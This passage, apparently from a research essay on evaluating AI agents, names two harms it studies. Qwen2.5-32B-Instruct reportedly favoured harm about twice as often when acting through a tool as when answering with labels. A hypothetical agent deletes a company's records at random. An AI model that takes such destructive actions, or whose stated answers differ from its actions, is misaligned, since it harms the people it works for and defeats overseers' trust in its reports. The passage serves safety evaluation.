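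She also shouldn't conclude that it is harmless. An agent can do harm if it keeps one harmful aim for long enough, even if it contradicts itself about everything else. Its answers may also be a poor guide to its actions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, favoured harm about twice as often when choosing with a tool as when choosing between two labels. A system can also be dangerous without a lasting aim. If an agent with access to a company's records does a million tasks a month and deletes the records at random once in every 10,000 tasks, the company will lose them about a hundred times a month.

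A low rate of harm in a realistic test is reassuring only if the system understood the situation and declined to do harm. In most of the mailbox runs, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct never reached a decision. A more capable model with the same priorities might find the messages, work out what they mean, and act on them.
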